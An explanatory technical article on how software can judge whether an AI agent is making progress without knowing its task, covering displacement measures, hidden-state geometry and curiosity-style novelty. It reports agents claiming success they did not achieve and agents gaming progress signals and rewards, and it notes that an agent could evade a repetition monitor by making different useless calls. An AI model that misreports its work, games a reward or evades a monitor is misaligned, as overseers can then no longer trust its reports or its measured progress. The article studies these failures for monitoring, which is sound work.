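# Detecting whether an agent is making progress without knowing its task

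## What a progress signal can know when the goal is unknown

A general progress signal is a number or an alarm that indicates whether an agent is making progress. Software computes it from the record of the agent's behaviour, without any description of the task. An agent is any system that repeatedly acts on its surroundings and receives the results, such as a robot arm, a program that plays a game, or a language model that edits files and runs commands. Agents can stay busy for a long time and achieve nothing, and often nobody notices until the end. If someone has written the goal down in a form that a computer can check, measuring progress mostly means running the check, so general signals are for tasks that have no such check.

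### The record of a run

A state is the full condition of the agent's surroundings at one moment, and an observation is the part of it that reaches the agent. An action is whatever the agent does next. In an example from *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an assistant has to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. The state includes every alarm with its time and on-off setting. Asking the app for the list of alarms is an action, and the returned list is an observation. Observations may not reveal the whole state, so an agent that never asks for the list again may not find out that a change failed to take effect.

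A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's states or observations and its actions in one run. For coding agents at Meta, *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records the user's messages, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls (requests to other software, such as reading a file) and their results. The user's messages state the task, so a general progress signal must leave them out.

Every signal also needs a representation, the description of the state from which it is computed. This may be a position, a screen image or a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A poor representation can hide progress or make it appear where there is none. If a signal uses raw screen images, a clock in the corner makes the state look new every minute. An agent that has fetched something looks the same as one that has not if the signal uses only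 positions. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a grid world in which the agent must pick up numbered flags in order. The state there has to include the flags collected so far, since the agent's cell alone would not show how much of the task it had done.

### Loops, stalls and wandering

An agent is in a loop when it repeats earlier actions and gets the same results. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps reading an unchanged file whose contents are already in its history. Using a language model as a classifier, they found loops in 5.21% of nearly 43,000 trajectories from ordinary use at Meta.

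In a stall, the agent keeps acting but its state does not change, even though the actions may all be different. If the state is the contents of the project's files, a coding agent that runs one diagnostic command after another and edits nothing has stalled. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on seven language models from 2025. In 28% of them, once the run could no longer succeed, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks. Loops and stalls overlap (repeatedly rereading an unchanged file is both), but an agent that adds a line, deletes it and adds it again is looping without stalling.

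Wandering, in which the agent keeps reaching different states that bring the task no nearer, is harder to detect. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. The agent then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder, taking sixteen steps in a row without an error, until the version-control program reported at step 23 that there was no repository there.

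In 24% of the failed runs, the agent mostly repaired the wrong problem after the point of no return. Those repairs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps, compared with 29% for repeating the same approach. An agent that repairs the wrong problem usually changes something with each attempt, so a monitor that looks only for repetition or inactivity can easily miss the failure.

### Measuring against the task

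The plainest remedy is to use the goal. Ma and colleagues do this with executable checks, small programs that each test one fact about the state. If a task has K checks, and C_m(s) is 1 when check m passes in state s and 0 when it fails, then progress is

Φ(s) = (C_1(s) + C_2(s) + … + C_K(s)) / K,

the fraction of checks passed. The alarm task has three: the wake-up alarm is set to 06:00, the gym alarm is off, the work alarm is off. An assistant that reads the list and announces that it has finished scores 0. One that changes the time and turns off the gym alarm but forgets the work alarm scores 2/3. Both have failed, and a plain pass-or-fail mark would not separate them. Reading the list leaves the fraction where it was, and a mistaken change can lower it.

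Such differences among failures are common. The researchers had their smallest model attempt each training task several times, and in 54.9% of the groups where every attempt failed, the attempts still differed in progress. Rewarding each turn by the change in Φ raised that model's completion rate on one test set to 71.5%, compared with 67.5% for the best method that used only final success. For the largest model, the two approaches performed nearly the same. The fraction is still a crude measure of progress, because every check counts equally no matter how much work it takes, and a task with one or two checks has almost no intermediate values.

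Robots rarely come with checks of this kind, because a program can't just look up whether a screw is straight. Researchers therefore train models to estimate progress from camera images. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models. Most receive the goal as a sentence, while others receive a picture of the finished state, a demonstration or a piece of code. A common way to get training data is to assume that later frames of a successful demonstration are closer to completion. This confuses progress with elapsed time, because a robot may spend a long time fumbling with a part as well as usefully aligning it.

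*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a progress model from NVIDIA and two universities, divides a task into subtasks. If k of K subtasks are complete and the current one is a fraction p of the way through, estimated progress is (k + p)/K. A robot halfway through the seventh of nine subtasks in assembling a model aeroplane has an estimated progress of 6.5/9. If it drops a screw, the estimate returns to 6/9, because the first six subtasks are still done. *Event2Reward* (2026) similarly requires predicted progress to fall when the robot loses something it had achieved. On 50 tasks absent from its training, Grana's error was 20.7% lower than that of the best competing model.

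Robotics papers call such models general-purpose, which is true in the sense that a single model covers many tasks. But the user still has to supply the task description and the list of subtasks. Progress means completion of that list, so the score depends on which subtasks the user includes.

A signal that needs none of this would be useful for open-ended work. A person who asks an agent to explore a dataset, for example, may have no finished state in mind. It would also help when the goal is clear but the checks do not exist, or nobody can run them halfway through. Ma and colleagues say that their method needs an accessible state and checks that software can rerun. Asking the agent about its progress is a weak substitute, because 26% of the failed runs in the study by Zhao and colleagues contained fabricated success. An operator may also want one monitor for all tasks. The assistant that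 Nanda and colleagues observed serves thousands of developers, so writing a progress measure for each request would be impractical.

### The parcel corridor

A toy world lets us compare the general signals on the same few runs. It is a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, with a wall at either end. The agent starts in cell 0 and at each step can go left, go right or stay. A parcel lies in cell 5, and the agent picks it up automatically on arriving there. The task is to bring the parcel to cell 0. The signals receive only the trajectory, not the task.

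| Run | Actions | Cells, from the start to step 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right five times, then left five times | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | The parcel is at cell 0: success |
| B | right and left in turn | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | The parcel is still at cell 5 |
| C | right ten times | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | The agent has carried the parcel to cell 10 |
| D | left ten times, against the wall | 0 throughout | The parcel is still at cell 5 |

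B is a loop. D is a stall, and also the simplest kind of loop, since the same push gets the same result every time. C's first five steps are the same as A's and are what the task requires, but from the sixth step the agent wanders while carrying the parcel. At step 5, no signal could distinguish A from C using the record so far, because the two records are identical.

The choice of representation matters even here. A full description of the state includes the agent's cell and whether it has the parcel, so in run A, cell 3 on the way out and cell 3 on the way back are different states. If the description includes only the cell, they are the same state, and this successful run ends where it began, as B and D do.

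### One run, several goals

If the parcel belongs at cell 10 instead, C succeeds and A has carried the parcel back the wrong way, even though the corridor and the agent's steps are unchanged. If the task is to stay at cell 0 and guard the door, D does it perfectly, and if it is to visit cell 1 five times, B succeeds.

Progress depends on both the trajectory and the goal, but a general signal depends only on the trajectory, so it gives the same value whatever the goal is. If a trajectory moves the agent toward one goal and away from another, a general signal can't be right about both, no matter how sophisticated it is or how much data went into it. For example, a step from cell 5 to cell 6 brings the agent nearer to every cell from 6 to 10 and takes it further from every cell from 0 to 5.

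Zhang and colleagues describe a test for robotic progress models in which the tester shows the model a video with the wrong instruction. The model's progress estimate should change, and if it doesn't, the estimate doesn't depend on the task. A general signal always fails this test because it is computed without any information about the task.

When the goal is unknown, a progress signal has to rely on things that usually accompany progress. An agent that is making progress tends to change its state, reach new situations and not repeat itself. Each of these is an assumption about tasks, and it holds better for some than for others. For example, an agent has to stay still while it waits for a long computation to finish, and it has to return to its starting point when it fetches something. A signal can therefore be useful across an operator's tasks and still be wrong about particular ones, and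 how often it is wrong has to be measured.

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies agents that learn a set of skills before they have a task. They learn without any reward, by maximising mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The paper proves that the resulting skills are not optimal for every possible reward, but are the best starting point against the least favourable reward, provided the agent later adapts in a certain way. The theorem is about learning skills, not judging runs, so it supports the argument only by analogy. The analogy is still fair, because a procedure that ignores the goal can be a sensible preparation for many goals without being right for each.

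Zhao and colleagues provide a partial measure of how much a monitor loses by not knowing the goal. They gave a language model the opening part of a coding agent's run and asked whether the run could no longer succeed. Given only the task's name, the monitor caught 18.2% of the runs that could not. When it was also given the task's core requirements, it caught 28.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from failures that can be recognised only by checking the run against a requirement. The catch rate rose from 3% to 22% where the agent had ignored an explicit instruction, but only from 38% to 42% where something in the environment had blocked it, because that kind of trouble is visible in the agent's behaviour.

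A monitor can recognize the website in the wrong folder as a failure only if it knows the requirement, because the same sixteen steps would have been sound work if the site had belonged there. The experiment is an imperfect test of a monitor that doesn't know the goal, since even a task's name reveals something about the goal. Even with the requirements, the monitor still missed more than 70% of cases.

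### Alarms, rewards and gaming

An operator can use a progress signal as an alarm or as a reward that the agent is trained to increase. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system that limits what coding agents spend, uses it as an alarm. When a simple rule suggests a loop, a language model receives a digest of the agent's last 24 actions, including commands and error types but not the task text, and judges whether the agent is stuck. The model still has some information about the goal, because its instructions mention progress towards passing tests. Errors in an alarm lead to false alarms and missed failures, whereas errors in a reward change the agent itself, because training favours any behaviour that raises the signal, even if it has nothing to do with the task.

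An agent games a progress signal when it raises the signal without making the progress the signal is meant to indicate, whether or not it intends to. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a learning agent for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. In the passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Their reward used the goal, so a description of the task does not by itself prevent gaming.

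Signals without a goal have the same weakness. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) supplemented the usual reward for success with a small reward for correctly predicting the next observation. In a simulator of household tasks, the agents learned to predict nearly perfectly but completed almost no tasks. This failure depended on how the training method rescaled rewards. When one step of the rescaling was removed, the agents did about as well as those trained without the prediction reward.

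An alarm is less exposed to gaming, but an agent that receives the warnings can still game it. The monitor at Meta sends its advice to the coding agent during the run, and an agent could stop a warning about repetition by making a different useless call. Nanda and colleagues count a run as recovered only if the agent has stopped the behaviour and makes clear progress, which a second language model has to judge.

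## Displacement efficiency: distance gained per distance travelled

Displacement efficiency is the straight-line distance between an agent's starting point and its current position, divided by the total distance it has travelled. Someone who walks ten kilometres in a straight line scores 1, while someone who runs ten kilometres in laps of a track and stops at the starting line scores 0. Using this measure to detect progress assumes that an agent with somewhere to go moves away from where it was, and that a stuck agent moves back and forth.

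### The ratio

Let s_0, s_1, …, s_n be the states in a run of n steps, and let d measure the distance between two states in the chosen representation. Net displacement is the distance from the first state to the last, D = d(s_0, s_n). Path length is the sum of the distances covered at each step, L = d(s_0, s_1) + d(s_1, s_2) + … + d(s_{n−1}, s_n). Displacement efficiency is

R = D / L.

No path is shorter than the direct distance between its ends, so R lies between 0 and 1. If the agent never moves, L is 0 and R is undefined. The calculation takes little computation, since it needs only the first state, the latest two states and a running total. The four runs in the parcel corridor have the following ratios.

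| Run | Net displacement | Path length | Efficiency by position | Efficiency with the parcel as a second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (success) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1/11 |
| B (loop) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C (wandering) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| D (stall) | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

When runs are scored by position, the only successful run gets the same score as the loop, and the run that takes the parcel to the wrong end gets the highest possible score. D also needs a separate rule for agents that do not move.

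A richer representation helps only a little. Suppose a second coordinate is 0 until the agent has the parcel and 1 afterwards, and the distance between two states is the sum of the changes in both coordinates. A then ends at a distance of 1 from its start after a path of 11, so it scores 1/11. If picking up the parcel counts for w cells instead of one, A scores w/(10 + w), which reaches one half only when the pick-up counts for as much as all of A's walking. C scores 1 whatever the weight. Setting such a weight requires deciding beforehand that the parcel matters, which is part of a task description.

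### The straightness index

Biologists have used this ratio for decades to describe animal tracks, calling it the straightness index. Benhamou (2004), in *How to Reliably Estimate the Tortuosity of an Animal's Path*, showed that the distance from start to goal divided by the path length reliably measures how well an animal finds its way to a goal, as when a pigeon flies home. The ratio is unreliable for an animal searching at random, because its value depends on how long the observer keeps recording. For random searches, Benhamou recommended sinuosity, an index that combines the length of the steps with the typical change of direction between them.

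A progress monitor that doesn't know the agent's goal has to use the last recorded state in place of the goal. The ratio of distance gained to distance travelled doesn't show whether the agent was heading for a destination or searching.

Postlethwaite, Brown and Dennis (2013), in *A New Multi-Scale Measure for Analysing Animal Movement Data*, proposed calculating the index for many stretches of a track, over a range of time scales, instead of once for the whole track. This makes a large difference for round trips. With a sliding window of five steps, run A scores 1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, dipping where the agent picks up the parcel and turns around. B scores 0.2 in every window, so the success (A) and the loop (B) no longer get the same score. C still scores 1 in every window.

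The window length matters a great deal. An agent that paced the corridor from end to end forever would score 1 in most five-step windows, because its loop is twenty steps long.

### What an aimless agent scores

A low ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the ratio for an agent that moves at random. Suppose an agent on an open line moves one cell left or right at each step, with equal probability. If X_i is +1 or −1 for the i-th step, its position after n steps is S_n = X_1 + … + X_n. Squaring this sum gives n terms X_i², each equal to 1, and products X_i X_j of different steps, which average zero because the steps are independent. So the mean of S_n² is n, and the agent is typically about √n cells from its start.

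The mean distance is slightly smaller than that, about √(2n/π), or 0.8√n. The path length is n, so the expected efficiency is roughly 0.8/√n, which is 0.25 after 10 steps, 0.16 after 25 and 0.08 after 100. With more dimensions, the 0.8 rises towards 1, but efficiency still falls in proportion to 1/√n. Run A's score of 0 is below the average for a coin-tosser on an open line.

A fixed threshold therefore penalises long runs. An agent that steps right 55% of the time and left 45% has a weak but real direction. Its expected efficiency is 0.18 after 25 steps, 0.12 after 100 and 0.10 after 1,000. An operator who set the alarm at 0.15 based on 25-step runs would flag this agent at 100 steps, even though it has typically advanced ten cells by then and is easier to tell from a coin-tosser than it was at 25 steps. The same threshold would let the average coin-tosser through at 25 steps. Single runs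 also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 for the coin-tosser at 25 steps, so one short run provides very little evidence.

Multiplying the ratio by √n removes most of the problem. The aimless agent then stays near 0.8 however long it runs, while the agent with a weak direction climbs from 0.9 to 1.2 to 3.2. The alternative is to compare only stretches of equal length.

### A progress checker for robots

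The best-known deployed method similar to displacement efficiency is the basic progress checker in Nav2, the standard navigation software for robots that run ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot programs. The checker measures displacement but uses a time limit instead of path length. It works in four steps.

1. When the robot starts to follow a route, the checker stores the robot's position and the time as a baseline.
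2. At each control cycle it calculates the straight-line distance between the baseline position and the current one.
3. If that distance exceeds a set radius, 0.5 metres by default, the current position and time become the new baseline.
4. If it does not, and more than 10 seconds (again the default) have passed since the baseline time, the check fails. The robot's controller gives up on the route, and the navigation system can try a recovery such as backing up.

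Because the baseline moves with the robot, the checker does not penalise a robot for returning to its starting point. A corridor version might require a move of at least two cells within four steps. A and C would pass, and B and D would set off the alarm at step 5, a better result than the whole-run ratio gives. The time allowance has to be generous, though. With two steps, the checker would stop A at step 7, when the agent had just turned around and was still within a cell of its last baseline.

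Turning on the spot does not change a robot's position, so a slow robot that must turn around before driving off may fail the basic check even though it is behaving correctly. Nav2 therefore has a second checker that also accepts a rotation, by default of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), as sufficient movement. This prevents the false alarm, but a robot that spins on the spot forever now passes too, even if each full turn takes two minutes.

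A robot driving in circles can pass the basic checker indefinitely. Two points on a circle of radius r that are an angle θ apart lie 2r sin(θ/2) from each other. On a circle with a radius of 0.3 metres, the robot is more than 0.5 metres from its baseline once it has gone 113 degrees around, which is 0.59 metres of driving. If it moves faster than about 6 centimetres per second, it gets there within 10 seconds, receives a new baseline and starts again. On a circle with a radius of 0.25 metres or less, it can't get more than 0.5 metres from any baseline, so it fails after 10 seconds.

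The ratio would easily detect the larger circle. After ten laps the robot has driven almost 19 metres but is at most 0.6 metres from its start, so its efficiency is at most 0.03. The checker misses this because it discards everything before the last baseline, which is also why it tolerates a return trip.

### Displacement inside a language model

As a language model writes out its reasoning, its hidden state moves, though not through physical space. The hidden state is the list of numbers from which the model computes its next token (a word or a piece of one). In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this movement to judge whether a chain of reasoning has reached the right answer, a method they call TRACED.

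TRACED takes the hidden state of the final layer at every token and rescales it, so that a direction counts for more if it has more effect on the model's choice of words. It then keeps only eight directions, the ones in which the movements of correct and incorrect chains differ most. If z_t is the resulting position after t tokens and the chain has T tokens, progress is

M = ‖z_T − z_0‖ / T.

M's denominator is the number of tokens rather than the length of the path. M is therefore closer to the Nav2 checker than to displacement efficiency, and a chain that takes larger steps can score higher without being straighter.

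Curvature, the other half of the method, is meant to capture hesitation. With v_t for one step and a_t for the difference between that step and the next, curvature at t is

κ_t = √(‖v_t‖² ‖a_t‖² − (v_t · a_t)²) / ‖v_t‖³,

and TRACED averages it over the chain. The formula has some odd properties. An exact reversal has zero curvature, because v and a then lie on the same line, so run B, which turns back at every step, would count as no more curved than C. The paper describes the measure as independent of scale, but it is not: halving every step doubles the curvature and leaves the shape of the path unchanged. Small steps thus lower M and raise the curvature at the same time, and the two numbers are not independent evidence.

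TRACED relies on the same random-walk argument. Jiang and colleagues model the hidden state as the sum of a drift, which represents logical direction, and random noise. Displacement grows in proportion to T if the drift dominates, and to √T if the drift vanishes. They assume, rather than derive, that correct reasoning is the first case and incorrect reasoning the second. A model that confidently pursues a mistaken idea also has strong drift, and they concede that displacement alone might miss the mistake.

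The measurements fit the assumption fairly well on average. For one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, displacement grew with the length of the chain to the power 0.82 when the answer was right and 0.53 when it was wrong. An exponent of 1 corresponds to a straight line and 0.5 to a random walk. Because both exponents are below 1, M falls with length in both groups. Doubling the length lowers M by about 12% for correct answers and 28% for incorrect ones, so a fixed threshold on M would again be biased against long runs.

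The main experiment used four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and six sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to social situations and the morals of fables. The researchers generated ten chains per question and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. TRACED learns the typical values of M and curvature for correct and incorrect chains, then calculates which group a new chain more probably belongs to. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct chain scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

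Across 24 combinations of model and question set, TRACED's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.87. It beat every competing method in 21 combinations, often by a very small margin. In the other three, a classifier trained on hidden states did better. Displacement alone scored between 0.58 and 0.82 and was more informative than curvature in all 24. A signal of this strength is useful for ranking chains, but using it as an alarm would produce many errors.

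M might not do as well at detecting a stuck agent. The researchers left out every chain that did not end properly, so the test excludes chains that repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, which are the clearest loops. M also describes a finished chain, while an alarm has to work before the chain ends. In mathematics, displacement often stayed flat during intermediate calculations and then jumped when the model solved part of the problem, so a monitor that checked during the flat stretch could mistake a calculation for a stall. If wrong chains tend to be longer, some of M's success may also come from dividing by T. The paper's robustness test does not rule this out, because it grouped problems by the number of steps in the reference solution.

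TRACED is also not strictly a general progress signal. The model has read the question, so its hidden states reflect the task, and the method needs about 400 labelled chains before its accuracy levels off. Leaving out the eight special directions made little difference for one model on school mathematics, lowering the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of accuracy, only from 0.828 to 0.813.

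Jiang and colleagues also tried the score as a reward. They trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, by a method that generates several answers to a question and reinforces the better ones. When every answer is wrong, a reward for correctness alone is the same for all of them, but the geometric score can still rank them. When one tenth of the normalised displacement minus curvature was added to the usual reward, the smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics was 44.0%, compared with 39.7% without it, and the larger model's was 71.2%, compared with 67.8%. Most of the reward still came from correct answers, so the experiment provides little evidence of what a model would do if it were rewarded mainly for displacement.

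### Hidden states of agents that act

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) extends a similar idea from reasoning chains, which involve no outside world, to agents that run commands and read the results for up to ten turns in a Linux shell, a database and a Python interpreter. Its method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, describes the movement of the hidden state with 28 numbers. One is displacement efficiency as defined above, with the final-layer state at each turn as the position. Others measure the similarity between successive states, the change from layer to layer, and the size of the shifts between reasoning, acting and reading feedback. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled runs, converts the 28 numbers into a probability of success.

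The researchers compared it with two alternatives. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, an existing method, uses only the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The Action Representation Probe, their own second method, ignores movement and looks at the content of the hidden state at the moments when the agent acts. The AUROC values were these:

| Model | Environment | Token probabilities | Movement of the hidden state | Hidden state at each action |
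|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Shell | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| | Database | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| | Python | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Shell | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| | Database | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| | Python | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Shell | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| | Database | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| | Python | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

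Movement predicted success worse than token probabilities did in four of the nine settings, by a wide margin in one, and worse than the probe did in eight. What the hidden state contained at the moment of action was therefore nearly always more informative about success than how it had moved.

Mammen and colleagues give no result for efficiency alone, so its contribution to these figures is unknown. Efficiency may partly reflect the number of turns. A run of ten turns has nine movements between states, and by the random-walk argument an aimless run of that length would score about a third. A run of two turns has only one movement, so it always scores 1. Agents that succeed quickly would then look efficient just because they stopped early.

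Such a monitor adds very little computation, since the model computes the hidden states anyway. But the operator needs access to them, which usually means running an open-weight model. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet normally receives only the text.

### When the representation decides

Embeddings make it possible to calculate displacement on the text itself. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a language model's output repeatedly becomes its next input. Tacheny calls any such process an agentic loop, whether or not it repeats itself. The paper defines three regimes. A contractive process settles into one region of meaning, an oscillatory one alternates among several, and an exploratory one never settles.

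To tell them apart, Tacheny measured the similarity of each text to the one before it and to the starting text, on a scale adjusted to match human judgements. A stretch of the run counts as settled if successive texts have a similarity of at least 0.8 and all stay within a set distance of their common centre, though up to two exceptions in a row are allowed.

The experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model, one starting sentence about music bringing people together, and two instructions, each applied for 50 rounds. When the model was told to make the sentence slightly more fluent without changing its meaning, successive versions were 0.82 to 0.95 similar, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. After 50 rounds the sentence still said that music connects people across cultures. When the model was told to summarise the text and then negate its main idea, successive versions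 were mostly 0.2 to 0.6 similar, similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2, and no stretch of the run counted as settled. Neither run entered the oscillatory regime.

The negation run had a much larger net displacement than the paraphrasing run, but its efficiency was very low. Embeddings of this kind all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere and no two can be more than 2 apart. Successive texts in the negation run were about 1 apart and its path was about 50 long, so its efficiency was at most 2/50, or 0.04. The same limit applies to any agent that keeps producing very different texts, including one working through a long list of unrelated and useful jobs. When steps are large, efficiency on a sphere falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of steps, which is faster than for a random walk on an open line.

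Neither regime is equivalent to progress or a lack of it. The paraphrasing run stalled in meaning because its instruction required that, and the negation run also followed its instruction. The study used one model and two deliberately extreme instructions, so it can show that such regimes exist, but not how common they are in real agents.

A change of representation can even reverse a ranking. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (Cao, Go and colleagues, 2026) covers scientists' abstracts, Reddit posts and news articles by 412 people, each followed for at least five years. For every document, three language models wrote a counterpart on the same topic and of the same length. Each author's documents were averaged by year, and the path length L is the sum of the distances between successive yearly averages.

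When the representation captured meaning, people moved further than their artificial counterparts in 75% to 85% of the pairs, depending on the model, but when it captured word choice, they did so in only 20% to 33%. The documents were identical in both comparisons, so the choice of representation reversed which group appeared to change more. These figures are for path length, not the efficiency ratio, but path length is the ratio's denominator, so there is no reason to expect the ratio to avoid such reversals. An agent that rewords the same failed idea can therefore appear to move or to stand still, depending on the embedding.

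### Detours, returns and drift

The corridor's run A fails by this measure because the task requires the agent to return. Many ordinary tasks also involve going back to an earlier state. Suppose a programmer suspects that a setting is causing a problem, changes it, runs the program, finds no difference and changes it back. The programmer has ruled out one cause, but the files are exactly as they were, so a monitor that computes efficiency from them gives a score of 0.

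Detours cause a milder version of the problem. In *Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) put models that process images, sound and text into simulated escape rooms. At the easiest level the agent only has to find the door, and successful runs went fairly directly towards it. At the harder levels the agent must first find a recorder that plays the password, and in some rooms another object. Successful runs at these levels left the route to the exit and spent more time around these objects than failed runs did. Many failed runs wandered near the centre of the room or in far corners.

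Dong and colleagues also calculate a path efficiency, but they divide the length of the shortest route to the exit by the distance the agent travelled. This requires knowing where the exit is, and they used it only at the level without detours. A measure based on the whole task could handle detours too. In the corridor, the shortest way to fetch the parcel takes ten steps, and A took ten, so it would score 1.

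Windows and moving baselines reduce the problem of returns, and counting the distinct states an agent has visited partly avoids it, but none of these methods helps with an agent that travels steadily in the wrong direction. Run C does exactly this. Zhao and colleagues described a realistic example, a coding agent that built a website in the wrong folder. If the distance between two states is the number of files that differ, each new page takes the project one file further from where it began, so a stretch in which the agent only adds pages has an efficiency of 1.

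Sometimes the measured movement isn't real. If a robot estimates its position from the turning of its wheels, it appears to drive away when it is stuck on a slippery floor with its wheels spinning, and it passes the Nav2 check. Similarly, if a text agent's state is represented by an embedding of the whole conversation, each added message may shift the embedding a little, so an agent that repeats the same failing command can seem to move slowly away from its starting point. Embedding only the latest result removes this effect, because the same error message always produces the same embedding.

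## Novelty: prediction error, learning progress and distance from past outcomes

Novelty measures compare what an agent encounters with what it, or earlier agents, encountered before. Unlike displacement, which compares where an agent is with where it began, novelty can be high for an agent that ends where it started, if it met something new on the way. Using novelty to detect progress assumes that an agent making progress keeps meeting unfamiliar situations, while a stuck one keeps meeting the same ones. Researchers devised nearly all of these methods as rewards, to make learning agents explore when the task itself rarely provides any, so most of the evidence is about training agents rather than monitoring them.

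### Error in predicting the next observation

A model can usually predict what comes next in a situation it has seen often, so the size of its prediction error can serve as a measure of novelty. Software can train such a model on the agent's experience and have it predict each observation. When the error is used as a reward, researchers call it curiosity. Predicting raw screen images works badly, because much of an image may change for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves in a breeze. No model will predict where each leaf goes, so the tree would always look new. The paper's method instead predicts a shorter description of the image.

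1. An encoder turns the observations before and after an action into two lists of numbers, φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}).
2. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. Training the encoder to help with this guess makes it keep what the agent's actions affect and gives it no reason to keep the rest.
3. A forward model predicts the second list from the first list and the action. Call the prediction φ̂(s_{t+1}).
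4. The novelty of the step is the squared error of that prediction, with η setting the scale:

r_t = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖².

The models go on learning, so the error shrinks for situations that the agent meets often.

Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a maze of nine rooms built from the game Doom. The only reward lay at least 350 steps from the start. An agent without curiosity never learned to reach it, and neither did one whose curiosity came from predicting raw pixels. With the encoder, the agent reached a perfect score in 66% of training runs, although there were only three runs per method. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level but could not get past a pit that required an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

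The agent got stuck at a certain point in the third level of Mario. It had already learned to predict everything before that point, so its curiosity reward fell almost to zero, and further training reduced the average distance it covered from 319 to 98. Novelty no longer gave any guidance as a reward, but its fall would have worked well here as an alarm that the agent was stuck.

### Matching a random network

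A large prediction error can mean that a situation is unfamiliar, but also that the outcome is random, or that the model lacks the information or the capacity to predict it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid the last two causes by posing an arbitrary problem that has a definite answer. A target network with random weights, which never change, turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, the predictor, trains on the observations that the agent collects and tries to produce the same list, f̂(x). Novelty is the squared difference:

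r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The numbers themselves have no meaning, but the method works because the predictor matches the target well on observations similar to its training data and poorly on others.

The best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may have to act correctly for hundreds of steps between rewards. With the novelty bonus added to the game's points, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human. No earlier method had beaten the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The same learning algorithm scored 2,497 without a bonus and 400 with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. An agent that received only the novelty bonus still found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level.

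Go-Explore soon beat that record by a wide margin. It returns to stored states and belongs with the visit counts of the next section. In *BYOL-Explore* (2022), a method based on predicting the agent's own learned representation outperformed both random network distillation and Pathak's method on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest. Random network distillation is now used mainly as a baseline. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), for example, compares it with reward functions written by a language model.

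The scores show that novelty helps an agent find rewards, but not that a novel step is progress. In one recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus rose sharply when the agent picked up an object or got past an obstacle, but also when it lost a life. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, probably because such dangerous moments remained rare in its experience. It also seldom finished the level, which requires saving two keys for the last two doors even though using them on nearer doors brings novelty much sooner.

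The link between novelty and success may also be unusually strong in games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents outscored a random player in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the representation. The researchers suggest that game designers place new things along the route they want players to take. Where designers had not done so, curiosity could do worse than random play. When curiosity-driven agents played both sides of Pong, neither was trying to win, and the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

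### Distance from past outcomes

Novelty search needs no predictor. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used it to evolve programs that steer a simulated robot. Each robot makes one attempt, and a short description of the outcome, such as its final position, represents its behaviour. The novelty of outcome x is its average distance from the k most similar outcomes, μ_1 to μ_k, among the current population and an archive of earlier robots:

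ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ_1) + … + dist(x, μ_k)) / k.

Outcomes that score above a threshold enter the archive. The most novel robots then produce the next generation, with small random changes. This cycle repeats, and the search uses the goal only to decide when to stop.

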